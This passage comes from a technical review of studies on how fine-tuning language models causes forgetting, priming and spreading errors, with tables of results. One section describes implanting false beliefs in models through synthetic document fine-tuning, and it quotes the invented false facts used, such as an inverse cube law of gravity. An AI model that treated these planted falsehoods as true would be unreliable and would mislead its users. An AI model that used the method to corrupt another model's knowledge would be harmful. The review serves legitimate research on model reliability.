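Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the names of new subjects affect forgetting. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The training was otherwise the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

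With 1,000 name-like places, the model lost several percentage points on facts it had known, and with a million it lost 39 points. With random identifiers, it lost between 0 and 4 points regardless of the number of places.

The researchers also made place names that were part real and part random, and trained on 10,000 places of each kind. They used cosine similarity to measure how closely the model's internal representation of each name matched its representations of real cities before any fine-tuning. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two representations point in the same direction.

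| Name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two parts random | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One part random | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones when the model represents their subjects in similar ways. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to answer "Greece" when asked where Milan is. This can happen without any contradiction, since Bergadena can be in Greece while Milan is in Italy.

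Contradiction may also increase with similarity along this scale. A name that begins like Bergamo could lead the model to guess that the place is in Italy, which would conflict with the fact that it is in Greece. A random identifier provides much less basis for a guess. Interference between similar subjects is still the more natural explanation, because the loss rises steadily with similarity. But the experiment didn't vary contradiction separately from similarity, and some facts about the places with realistic names may conflict with the model's guesses, as some facts in the invented biographies do.

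The result also helps in judging the 93% figure for new facts. Losing a few points seems normal after training on 1,000 new facts about subjects with ordinary names, so Clemente and colleagues probably didn't choose unusually harmless ones. But we shouldn't expect the same retention after training on a hundred thousand or a million.

### Priming by surprising text

Improbable text can also affect a model without making it forget. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on a strange passage about hurricanes that linked joy with the color vermilion. Afterwards, a model used "vermilion" to describe sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers use the term "priming" for this effect, in which a word from the new text becomes more likely in contexts where it doesn't belong.

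They built a collection of 1,320 passages around 12 keywords, including "vermilion", "Guatemala", "electrician" and "haggis". The passages ranged from simple true statements through exaggerations and falsehoods to scrambled words. In separate runs, the researchers inserted each passage into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data, then tested the model with unrelated prompts on the same theme. For a passage about vermilion, these were other prompts about colors. The priming score is

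$$S = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword})}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword})}$$

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave to the keyword in its passage before training. When this probability was below about one in a thousand, training usually caused priming. Above that level, it caused very little. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It was already visible after three exposures to a passage, even when the passage appeared in only one of every 20 batches. Priming was much weaker when the prompts were about a different theme, such as jobs or countries.

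A model can have a high priming score without having lost anything, so these scores don't measure retention. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100, but the model will almost always give the same answer as before. Sun and colleagues also report cases in which the keyword replaced an answer the model had previously given with high confidence, so some priming is real damage.

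The link between low keyword probability and priming also doesn't show whether contradiction matters, because a keyword can be improbable when the passage is false, merely odd, or in random word order. The researchers also measured the model's entropy at the keyword, which predicted priming less reliably than probability did. But testing each measure separately doesn't show whether an improbable keyword does more harm when the model assigns high probability to a different word.

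Sun and colleagues tested whether low probability causes priming. They took the 48 passages with the strongest effects and rewrote them so that intermediate descriptions led up to the keyword. A passage might mention a bright red pigment before naming vermilion. The rewrites kept the meaning of each passage but made the keyword much less surprising. They reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original passages. In PaLM 2, simple rewording and adding the logical consequences of a passage both reduced priming less, so extra variety in the text is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

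Sun and colleagues' other remedy was to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes and keep the rest. In PaLM 2, this cut priming by a median of 96%, with little effect on how well the model had learned the passage and no loss in its ability to predict ordinary Wikipedia text. Discarding only 4% had a mild effect. They found this remedy by accident and don't know why it works, nor have they explained why improbable keywords cause priming. One possibility is that a surprising word requires a bigger change to the model. That would fit PaLM 2, where priming grew along with memorization of the passage, but Gemma and Llama didn't show the same link.

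### Contradiction, low probability and length of training

Long training alone can't explain forgetting. PaLM 2-S kept almost all its knowledge after 50 epochs on HighlyKnown facts, although this is weak evidence because familiar facts barely change the weights. In a better test, Qwen learned a million new facts about the random identifiers and lost at most four points.

Training does matter when the new facts are the kind that interfere with old ones. With Unknown facts, the difference between stopping early and training for 50 epochs was about 40 points. The form of the training text can matter just as much. O'Neill and colleagues found that after 20 updates, a model answered 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly when the updates repeated a single statement, and 46% when every update used varied examples. Most of the training facts conflicted with world knowledge in both cases,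 so the presence of contradictory facts alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets.

A surprising answer may be enough to cause priming but not heavy forgetting. In PaLM 2-S, Unknown facts did more damage than WeaklyKnown ones, to which the model had given some probability, and this suggests that low probability matters. But before training, Qwen had no basis for connecting a random identifier with the right country, and learning the connection did very little damage.

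Contradiction isn't clearly necessary for forgetting either. The results for name-like places are the best evidence that new facts alone can cause heavy forgetting, though some of those facts may have conflicted with the model's guesses. These studies don't show how much contradiction adds when everything else is equal. Researchers could measure this by training on two sets of facts with equally familiar subjects and the same starting probability for the training answer. In the first set, the model would be confident of a different answer, and in the second, it would spread its probability over many answers. If both sets got the same number of training steps, any extra forgetting after training on the first set would be hard to attribute to surprise, similarity or length of training.

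## False facts written into newer models

Fine-tuning on false facts can also badly damage models released in 2025 and 2026. In the worst case below, Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, was trained on 100 false facts and then gave wrong answers to about 90% of the unrelated questions it had previously got right. The amount of damage depends heavily on the form of the training.

These studies test whether contradictory updates do broad damage. None of them measured retention after a matched set of consistent updates, so they can't show whether consistent updates do less damage.

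### Twenty invented facts in sequence

O'Neill and colleagues wrote their twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter for 24 steps and merged it into the weights before starting the next. In some runs, the training data repeated one statement in two fixed formats. In others, it consisted of 24 varied examples, which were rewordings of the fact, questions and answers about it, descriptions of a consequence, or contrasts with the ordinary rule.

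Some of the test questions about the first nineteen facts only required the model to recall the fact. Others required the model to use it, such as by working out whether a vessel made of zorvathine, the metal that melts in the cold, would stay solid with liquid nitrogen inside. Under the strict grading, the model scored 1% on these questions with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples, as already mentioned. A second set of invented facts gave a similar gap, with scores of 2.9% and 36.8%.

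Varied examples might help because the model learns each fact more firmly, or because each later update does less damage. To find out which, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact into the model, then ten more, and varied the form of the original fact and the later ones independently. They repeated this for 24 original facts and three random seeds. The table gives the percentage of questions about the original fact that the model still answered correctly.

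| Form of the original fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Changing the form of the later facts raised accuracy by an average of 37.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Changing the form of the original fact made no clear difference. Whether a model retains a fact therefore depends on its later training, and careful training on the fact itself does little to protect it.

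The later facts were the same in every run, so they conflicted with the model's knowledge equally in each. The 37.6-point gap must therefore come from the training. Some of it may be due to the size of the weight changes, which O'Neill and colleagues did not control. They point out that 24 steps on one sentence move the weights further than 24 steps on different examples.

Another cause may be that a model that sees only one sentence during an update learns to produce it in reply to almost any question. Consistent with this, among facts that the model could no longer use at all after training on repeated statements, 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact written later. Training on varied questions may give the model some practice at telling when a fact applies. The model usually still gave the older facts' statements more probability than it had before learning them, so traces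 of those facts remained.

### Distillation and separated updates

O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each token. Their teacher was a copy of the same model with the new fact in its prompt, so the student learned to answer as if the fact were in its own prompt. In off-policy distillation, the teacher wrote the answers in advance. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers during training, and the teacher supplied its probabilities at every token.

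The on-policy runs measured the mismatch between student and teacher with forward KL divergence, which weights each token by the probability the teacher assigns it, and reverse KL, which uses the student's probability instead.

| Training method | Accuracy on the first nineteen facts (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on repeated statements | 1 |
| Off-policy distillation | 13 |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27 |
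| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31 |
| Fine-tuning on varied examples | 46 |

All the distillation runs used the varied prompts. Distillation was at least twice as accurate when the student wrote its own answers as when it was trained off-policy, but ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples still did better. These scores cover every question about the nineteen facts, including any the model never learned to answer, so distillation may have scored lower partly because the student learned less. The teacher had also been trained on all the earlier updates and could have passed on any damage they did.

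Another idea was to keep the updates separate, since a new fact should interfere less with the old ones if each LoRA addition responds to different directions in the model's internal space. O-LoRA encourages this by adding a penalty to the loss when the new addition's input directions overlap with those of earlier ones. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the penalty reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029. Accuracy on questions that required the model to use the earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to mean much over three runs.

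The overlap was tiny even without the penalty, close to what randomly chosen directions would give in a model of this size. The penalty therefore had little to remove, so the result doesn't show that overlap is harmless. The model forgot most of the earlier facts anyway. The result fits the finding by Clemente and colleagues that moving contradictory updates to little-used neurons did not protect old facts.

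### Loss of general ability

O'Neill and colleagues also tested knowledge and skills from the model's original training with a small set of 100 items: 40 school mathematics problems, 40 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and 20 tasks that check whether the model follows formatting instructions. After they wrote twenty facts into the model using varied examples, the average score fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

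That's a large loss from twenty facts, especially since training on varied examples was the gentler method. The test items were unrelated to the invented facts, so the damage was broad. It's harder to tell what kind of damage it was, because the overall score doesn't separate the three kinds of item. Training on short factual answers could make a model less likely to work through a mathematics problem step by step, which would lower the score without removing any knowledge.

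The model also became worse at using information in its prompt. When the prompt contained a new invented fact, accuracy on questions about using that fact fell from 83.3% before the sequence of updates to 73.9% afterwards.

### False answers in a graph of true facts

Zhang and colleagues tested many more facts from the model's original training. They built a graph in which entities are points and each fact is a line from its subject to its object. A language model proposed facts, working outwards from a few reliable ones, and the researchers kept those they could verify in Wikidata, a public database. The graph has about 100,000 entities and 433,000 facts.

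Two facts are one link apart if they share an entity. Suppose an update moves the capital of France to Lyon. The fact that France uses the euro is one link away, the fact that the European Central Bank issues the euro is two links away, and the location of the bank's headquarters is three.

For each false fact, Zhang and colleagues generated 150 question-and-answer pairs. They mixed these with 400 neutral factual questions from distant parts of the graph and 100 questions from other domains, to help preserve the model's other answers. They trained with LoRA for up to eight passes in batches of four (about 1,300 steps), stopping early if the loss became very small.

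The table shows the flip rate over about 139,000 pairs of an updated fact and a tested fact.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 33.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 21.3 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the smallest model as the most resistant to spreading errors, but it ranks second worst on these pooled rates. There's no clear trend with size, and Gemma's lower rate may be due as much to its model family as to its 31 billion parameters.

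In a separate comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, the losses were heavier and hardly depended on distance beyond the first link.

| Links from the updated fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate (%) | 93.9 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 74.6 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as errors spreading through connected knowledge, but it looks more like general damage, with some extra loss among the nearest facts. If damage spread from fact to fact, we would expect it to fade with distance, yet the flip rate was only five points lower for facts five links from the update than for facts two links away. A fact five links away usually has no meaningful relation to the update.

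A stable score on the study's 50 unrelated questions would have been good evidence against indiscriminate damage. But Zhang and colleagues report no score, so the questions can't support either interpretation.

### A hundred false facts at once

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained two of the models on batches of 100 false facts from either CounterFact or MQuAKE-CF, a set of edits that other researchers designed to test multi-step questions. They then tested the models on facts that shared no entity with the updates. These are the flip rates without any added protection.

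| Source of the false facts | Qwen3.5-9B (%) | Gemma-4-31B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 89.9 | 76.5 |
| MQuAKE-CF | 89.7 | 9.3 |

In three of the four cases, the model lost more than three quarters of the unrelated facts it had known. GPT-2-small kept 24% of its old facts after full fine-tuning on 100 contradictions, and Qwen3.5-9B kept about 10% after training with LoRA. These losses remove one doubt about the results of Clemente and colleagues, because the models had learned the test facts in their original training and those facts shared no object with the updates.

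Gemma's 9.3% flip rate shows that 100 false facts don't always cause a collapse, but the figure is unstable. It rose to 35.1% when Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's answers to randomly chosen facts, which should have reduced forgetting. They describe the runs without this penalty as updating without rehearsal, so those runs may also have lacked the neutral questions that accompanied the single-fact updates.

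### Facts about much-referenced entities

Zhang and colleagues counted how many facts in the graph point to each entity and called a fact popular if many others share its answer. Popular facts flipped more often in all four models, even when the update concerned something obscure. Updates to popular facts also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B.

A fact counts as popular here if many other facts have the same answer, so it needn't be well known. For example, the fact that a small company is based in the United States is popular in this sense. A model may get such a question right by falling back on a common answer, without knowing much about the company, and an update that changes its usual guesses could easily change that answer. This may explain the result, which seems surprising because a model should have seen popular entities more often in training. Zhang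 and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the popularity of the answer and not how often the whole fact appears in text.

They suggest that popular facts share internal pathways with many others. In all three models they examined, they found that updates to popular facts changed the model's attention to neighbouring entities more than updates to rare facts did. Results for more distant entities were mixed.

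They also checked whether the models were simply confusing similar names, such as Apple Inc. and Apple Corps. For each pair of entities, they counted how many letters would have to change to turn one name into the other. The flip rate was 63.5% for pairs with very similar names, but fewer than 1% of pairs were that similar. About 90% of pairs had names with little resemblance, and their flip rate was still about 35%. Among facts at the same distance from the same update, similarity in spelling had almost no correlation with which ones flipped.

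Confusion over spelling therefore can't explain most of the damage. The interference that Kaplan and colleagues found between similar subjects could still explain it, because names with different spellings can have similar representations inside a model. Milan and Bergamo, for example, have few letters in common, but both are cities in northern Italy.

### Plausible and implausible facts

False statements vary in how strongly they contradict what a model has learned. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 false facts of four kinds.

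| Kind of fact | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia dropped its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
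| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts by synthetic document fine-tuning. For each fact, a language model receives a long description of a world where the fact is true, with explanations and consequences. The model then writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B, one fact at a time, on 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

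The method worked well for most facts. One model, trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, used the higher temperature when writing oven software. Except on the least plausible facts, models generally kept to the false version when another model argued against it for four turns. They also kept to it when researchers told them that the models had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles.

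Egregiously false facts took hold less firmly. A model trained on a false inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could also identify the law as an error when asked to criticize a text that relied on it. Training had changed some of the model's answers without replacing its earlier knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues found a similar difference in the internal activations of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in the model, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate true statements from false ones using these activations. The probes detected most of the false facts but missed all those set after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events, so the model represented the facts they missed much as it did real knowledge.

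The probability a model gave to the false answer before training was a good predictor of how well the false fact could be implanted. In a statistical fit across the 24 facts, it explained about 60% of the variation on most measures. The model's own rating of a fact's plausibility was a weaker predictor. Models typically began to accept false facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and adding more continued to help with egregious facts.

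So contradiction may do some of its damage indirectly. When the old knowledge is strong, a developer will have to train longer before the model reliably gives the new answer, and the extra training can itself cause forgetting. Clemente and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale, since their contradictions needed twice as many epochs as their new facts.

In this study, facts set after the training cutoff come closest to consistent updates. They aren't quite novel, because the models often treated the false versions as plausible before any fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues compared how firmly training implanted each kind of fact, but this comparison doesn't show whether the egregious facts made the model lose more of its other knowledge.

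The measured side effect was that models mentioned the implanted fact when they shouldn't. After training on false documents about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model could bring up the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced this, as did starting each document with a marker that the model did not have to predict. The model then learned to raise the topic mainly when the marker was present.

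These mentions show how widely an update can affect a model, though they are not lost knowledge. In the small model Qwen3-1.7B, training on the synthetic documents alone shifted the internal activations towards the implanted fact, even when the model processed ordinary web pages on other subjects.

### Known and unknown facts in the same run

In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a set of 2,000 facts, 400 for each of five relations, after replacing every correct answer with a wrong one. The model had known only 30% of the original facts, so the wrong answers contradicted its knowledge in those cases. The rest were closer to novel facts, apart from any for which the model already had a confident wrong guess.

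Afterwards, the model gave the false answer for 66% of the facts it had known and 56% of those it had not. In this run, contradictions were therefore no harder to write into the model than the other statements. However, the known facts may have involved more familiar names, which could have made them easier to learn.

The model often kept the old answers alongside the new ones. For 37% of the known facts, it produced both, and for 12% it produced only the true answer. For 21% it gave neither, so it had lost the true answer without learning the false one. That resembles the failed updates in GPT-2-small, but here the model lost the facts the researchers were trying to change. Wu and colleagues did not test how this training affected unrelated facts.

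They did run that test after teaching the same model invented facts. They used multiple-choice questions to test its knowledge of old facts. Some questions covered the relations in the training data, and others covered ten other relations, such as a record label or a product's manufacturer. All figures are percentages.

| Learning rate | New facts correct | Old facts, trained relations | Old facts, other relations |
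|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 58 | 71 |
| 0.000001 | 23 | 55 | 68 |
| 0.000003 | 91 | 42 | 55 |
| 0.000005 | 94 | 41 | 56 |
| 0.000008 | 95 | 35 | 41 |

Raising the learning rate from 0.000003 to the highest value added four points to the score on new facts but lowered the score on old facts about other relations by another 14. A developer looking only at the score on new facts would see a slight improvement.

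The multiple-choice scores may exaggerate the loss of knowledge. When the model had to write out its answers, its accuracy on the other relations rose from 17% to 26% at a learning rate of 0.000003, and fell below its starting point only at the highest rate. Some of the damage may have come from the unusual form of the training text. In the first of two training phases, the model memorized facts with a meaningless token in place of the relation. Its score on a general test of academic subjects dropped from 39% to 33% after that phase, then recovered to about 40% once the model had trained on natural questions.

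### Broad and local damage

The studies differ in too many ways to compare the size of the damage directly. The table lists the main differences among those that trained models on false facts.

| Study | Model size (billions) | Training on false facts | Other material | Damage measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | 4 | 20 facts in sequence, 24 steps each | None | 54–99% of answers about earlier facts wrong; general score down 19 points |
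| Zhang and colleagues, single facts | 2–31 | 150 questions per fact, up to about 1,300 steps | 500 other questions | 21–52% of connected facts lost |
| Zhang and colleagues, batches | 9 and 31 | 100 facts together | Apparently none | 9–90% of unrelated facts lost |
| Slocum and colleagues | 70 | 40,000 documents per fact | 40,000 web pages | Unwanted mentions of the new fact |
| Wu and colleagues | 1.5 | 2,000 facts together | None mentioned | True answer gone for half of the overwritten facts |

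The batches of 100 false facts provide the clearest evidence of broad damage, and the general test by O'Neill and colleagues also suggests it. None of the studies shows damage confined to connected facts. The graph experiment might have shown this, but the score for unrelated questions, which is needed to tell, is missing. Gemma's result on MQuAKE-CF comes closest to an update with limited side effects.

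Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen lost more than the 2-billion-parameter one. But *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes an experiment with synthetic documents in which a 3-billion-parameter model also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same, while an 8-billion-parameter model preserved them more reliably. Larger models may be better at confining an update under some kinds of training.

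Mixing in true answers did not prevent heavy losses either. In the single-fact updates, other questions outnumbered those about the false fact by more than three to one, yet the models still lost between a fifth and a half of the connected facts they had learned earlier. We can't tell how much the other questions helped, because no run left them out.

Variety has the best evidence, because O'Neill and colleagues changed the form of the examples while keeping the false facts the same. But variety isn't enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues used 150 differently worded questions for each fact and still found large losses, perhaps because they trained for up to fifty times as many steps. None of the studies here measured retention after different amounts of training on the same contradiction.

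The invented facts in the experiment by Wu and colleagues contradicted nothing the model knew, yet at the highest learning rate its multiple-choice score on unrelated relations fell by 30 points. Qwen3.5-9B lost knowledge after learning 100 false facts, but it would probably have lost some of that knowledge after learning 100 novel ones too, and the 90% flip rate doesn't measure how much.

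## Conflicting tokens in ordinary fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a model to improve a skill, such as solving mathematics problems or using software tools, rather than to change facts. The standard method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers from people or from a stronger model. This can still cause heavy forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that scores for general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points in its experiments. After training on nutrition data, for example, Qwen3-8B correctly acknowledged that a query wasn't about food 10.7% of the time, down from 99.6%.

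*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of forgetting mainly to "confident conflicts", which are training tokens that the model assigned a low probability while confidently predicting a different token. Suppressing the updates from these tokens reduced forgetting in their experiments. But many of these tokens seem to conflict with the model's wording rather than its knowledge, and other researchers found heavy forgetting after training on data that should contain very few of them.

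### Confident conflicts in training data

Diao and colleagues collected mathematics problems from public datasets, generated solutions with the large model Qwen3-235B, and kept 19,000 that were correct. They then plotted each training token by the probability the model gave it and the entropy of the model's prediction at that point. One prominent cluster had low probability and low entropy.

They made the same plot for on-policy data, which is used in reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This plot lacked the cluster of confident conflicts. That is almost inevitable, because a model that gives a token a probability of 0.98 will write a different one only once in 50 attempts. The two kinds of data do differ in this way, but the difference doesn't show that confident conflicts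 cause forgetting.

A pilot experiment tested this more directly by ignoring the loss on every token in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. The model still read these tokens as context but didn't learn to predict them. The change nearly eliminated the forgetting that standard fine-tuning caused on general tests. The ignored tokens made up at most 15% of the data and probably far less, since a model that is confident of the next token is usually right.

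### Weighting the loss by entropy

Ignoring tokens completely also made the model worse at learning the new task, so Diao and colleagues replaced the cutoff with a gradual weight. Their method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, minimizes

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde{H}_t \ln p_t, \qquad \tilde{H}_t = \frac{H_t}{\ln 20}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the training token at position $t$. $H_t$ is the entropy over the model's 20 most likely tokens at that position. The maximum entropy for 20 candidates is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, so the weight $\tilde{H}_t$ lies between 0 and 1. If every weight were 1, the formula would be the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

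In the earlier example, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 and "Lyon" 0.001. If the rest is spread over 18 other tokens, the entropy is about 0.16 and the weight about 0.05, so the sentence "The capital of France is Lyon" has about a twentieth of its usual influence. If the model instead spreads its probability evenly over 20 birthplaces for the invented Orla Vintresk, the weight is close to 1 and the model learns her birthplace at nearly full strength. Familiar tokens also get a low weight, but this matters little because they would hardly change the model at full weight.

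The table shows how many percentage points average scores moved from their starting point. The general tests were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), IFEval (following instructions), and CLUEWSC (working out what a pronoun refers to in Chinese).

| Model | New skill | General tests, standard | General tests, entropy-weighted | New skill, standard | New skill, entropy-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
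| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Mathematics | −4.6 | −1.0 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | −3.2 | −1.1 | +22.7 | +21.7 |
| GLM4-9B | Mathematics | −6.0 | −3.9 | +5.6 | +4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Medicine | −4.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Tool use | −6.3 | −3.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 |

Entropy weighting reduced the loss in every case, usually with little reduction in the new skill. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen is the most convincing example because it learned a great deal of mathematics under both methods. Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained only about one point under either, so it's hard to say that it learned equally well from both.

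The averages don't show which abilities the models lost. Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost 10.7 points on the Chinese pronoun test after standard training in mathematics, but only 0.6 on MMLU. (Its three general scores average 76.8, not the 76.5 in the paper, so the overall drop may have been 4.3 points.) Entropy weighting helped less on MMLU, which is the closest of the three to a test of factual knowledge. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen lost 7.2 points on it with standard fine-tuning and 5.1 with entropy weighting, and GLM4-9B lost 12.9 and 9.4, so about 70% of the loss remained in both models.

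### Conflicts over wording

Diao and colleagues made word clouds of the tokens in different parts of their plot. High-entropy tokens included "vary", "depends" and "reconstruct", which tend to occur where an argument could continue in several ways. Tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly were mostly mathematical notation and function words. They describe the confident conflicts as mostly specific names, rare terms and noise, with examples including "Jayden" and "modpacks" (collections of modifications for a video game).

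A name such as Jayden in a mathematics problem doesn't contradict any fact. The model may have predicted that the solution would continue with "He" or "The", and either would have been just as correct. In the researchers' example of a confident conflict, the model predicts "ball" where the training text uses "truncated icosahedron", though both terms can describe a football.

The solutions were also correct, so few of these tokens can have been part of false statements. Some may have corrected mistakes the model would have made, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct already solved 94% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Word clouds show only common examples, so we don't know what share of the conflicts were about facts.

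An experiment in *ProFit* (2026) also suggests that many improbable tokens are interchangeable wording. Models trained only on the more probable tokens did better at the new task than models trained on all of them, while models trained only on the improbable tokens did far worse. The experiment measured learning, not forgetting, and didn't separate confident conflicts from other improbable tokens.

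Cross-entropy loss is computed the same way whether tokens conflict over wording or over a fact, so the two kinds of conflict might do damage in the same way. If so, a developer could harm a model's knowledge by fine-tuning it on text that is entirely true. In that case, though, the experiments by Diao and colleagues are evidence about unexpected tokens in general, and only indirect evidence about contradictory facts.

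### Whether confidence is the cause

Diao and colleagues report no run in which they ignored an equal number of other tokens. Randomly chosen tokens would be a weak control, because the model already predicts most tokens well, so they barely affect its weights. Ignoring an equal number of improbable tokens where the model was uncertain would be more informative. If forgetting fell just as much, low probability would be enough to explain the pilot's result, and the model's confidence in another token wouldn't matter.

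The pilot may also have reduced forgetting partly because the model learned less. In a related test, the researchers ignored the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's mathematics score fell from 68.3 before fine-tuning to 65.6. The gradual weights mostly avoid this problem, since the mathematics scores stayed close to those from standard fine-tuning.

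Other weighting methods provide a partial control, because they use the probability of the training token and ignore entropy. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) sets out the formulas for several of them. DFT (dynamic fine-tuning) multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability. TALR reduces a token's weight exponentially as its loss rises. A third method, from Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, uses

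$$w(q) = q\left[\ln\frac{0.93}{0.07} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right]_+$$

where $q$ is the probability of the training token and the subscript means that negative values become zero. The weight is highest when $q$ is a little over one half.

| Method | Familiar "Paris" | Novel "Lyon" | Contradictory "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy-adaptive | 0.05 | about 1 | 0.05 |
| DFT | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
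| InfoSFT | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

These are weights for the sentences in the running example. They are comparable only within a row, because the learning rate and the optimizer can rescale all of a method's weights together.

DFT did not protect models well from forgetting in the mathematics experiments by Diao and colleagues. General scores fell by 3.0 points in the smallest model, 4.1 in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and 8.4 in GLM4-9B, and the last two drops were larger than with standard fine-tuning. DFT suppresses confident conflicts even more than entropy weighting does, so it should have protected the models well if those conflicts were the main cause of forgetting. TALR also did worse than standard fine-tuning in two of the three models.

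DFT may also do harm by further raising the probability of tokens to which the model already gives moderate probability, which could hide a benefit from suppressing conflicts. Still, the results fit poorly with the claim that confident conflicts are the main cause of forgetting. They are easier to explain if entropy weighting helps partly for another reason, such as concentrating training on positions where the model spreads probability over many tokens.

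Sabbaghi and colleagues object that DFT gives too little weight to improbable tokens, which often contain the behavior the model has yet to learn. InfoSFT gives these tokens relatively more weight, though the weight still shrinks towards zero for extremely improbable ones. They report that InfoSFT balanced learning and forgetting better than standard fine-tuning or DFT on a set of science questions. InfoSFT treats "Lyon" the same whether it is novel or contradicts what the model has learned, so forgetting can be reduced without taking the model's confidence into account.

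In the available independent test of entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, standard training caused little forgetting for the method to prevent. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, trained three Qwen models on mathematics with LoRA for one epoch. The models' average scores on general tests rose by between 2 and 6 points under standard training, and by another 0.2 to 1.0 with entropy weighting. Two of the models specialized in mathematics and the third had no earlier instruction training, so all three may have improved simply by learning how to answer questions.

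Entropy weighting also gave no higher mathematics scores than plain LoRA in these runs, except on one model, where it scored less than one point higher. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it scored 14.4, against 15.5 for plain LoRA and 32.8 for DFT. The test shows that the ranking of these methods depends heavily on the model and training settings, but it neither confirms nor refutes the original results on forgetting.

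### Training on the model's own answers

If confident conflicts were the main problem, training a model on text it wrote itself should be safe. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of training Llama and Qwen models. Two were supervised training on correct answers, which came either from the larger Llama-3.3-70B or from the model itself before training. The third was reinforcement learning, in which the model kept writing new answers as it changed. The table shows the average drop, in percentage points, on tasks the model wasn't being trained for.

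| Model | Training task | Larger model's answers | Own initial answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Following instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | General knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Arithmetic | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Following instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | General knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
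| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Arithmetic | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

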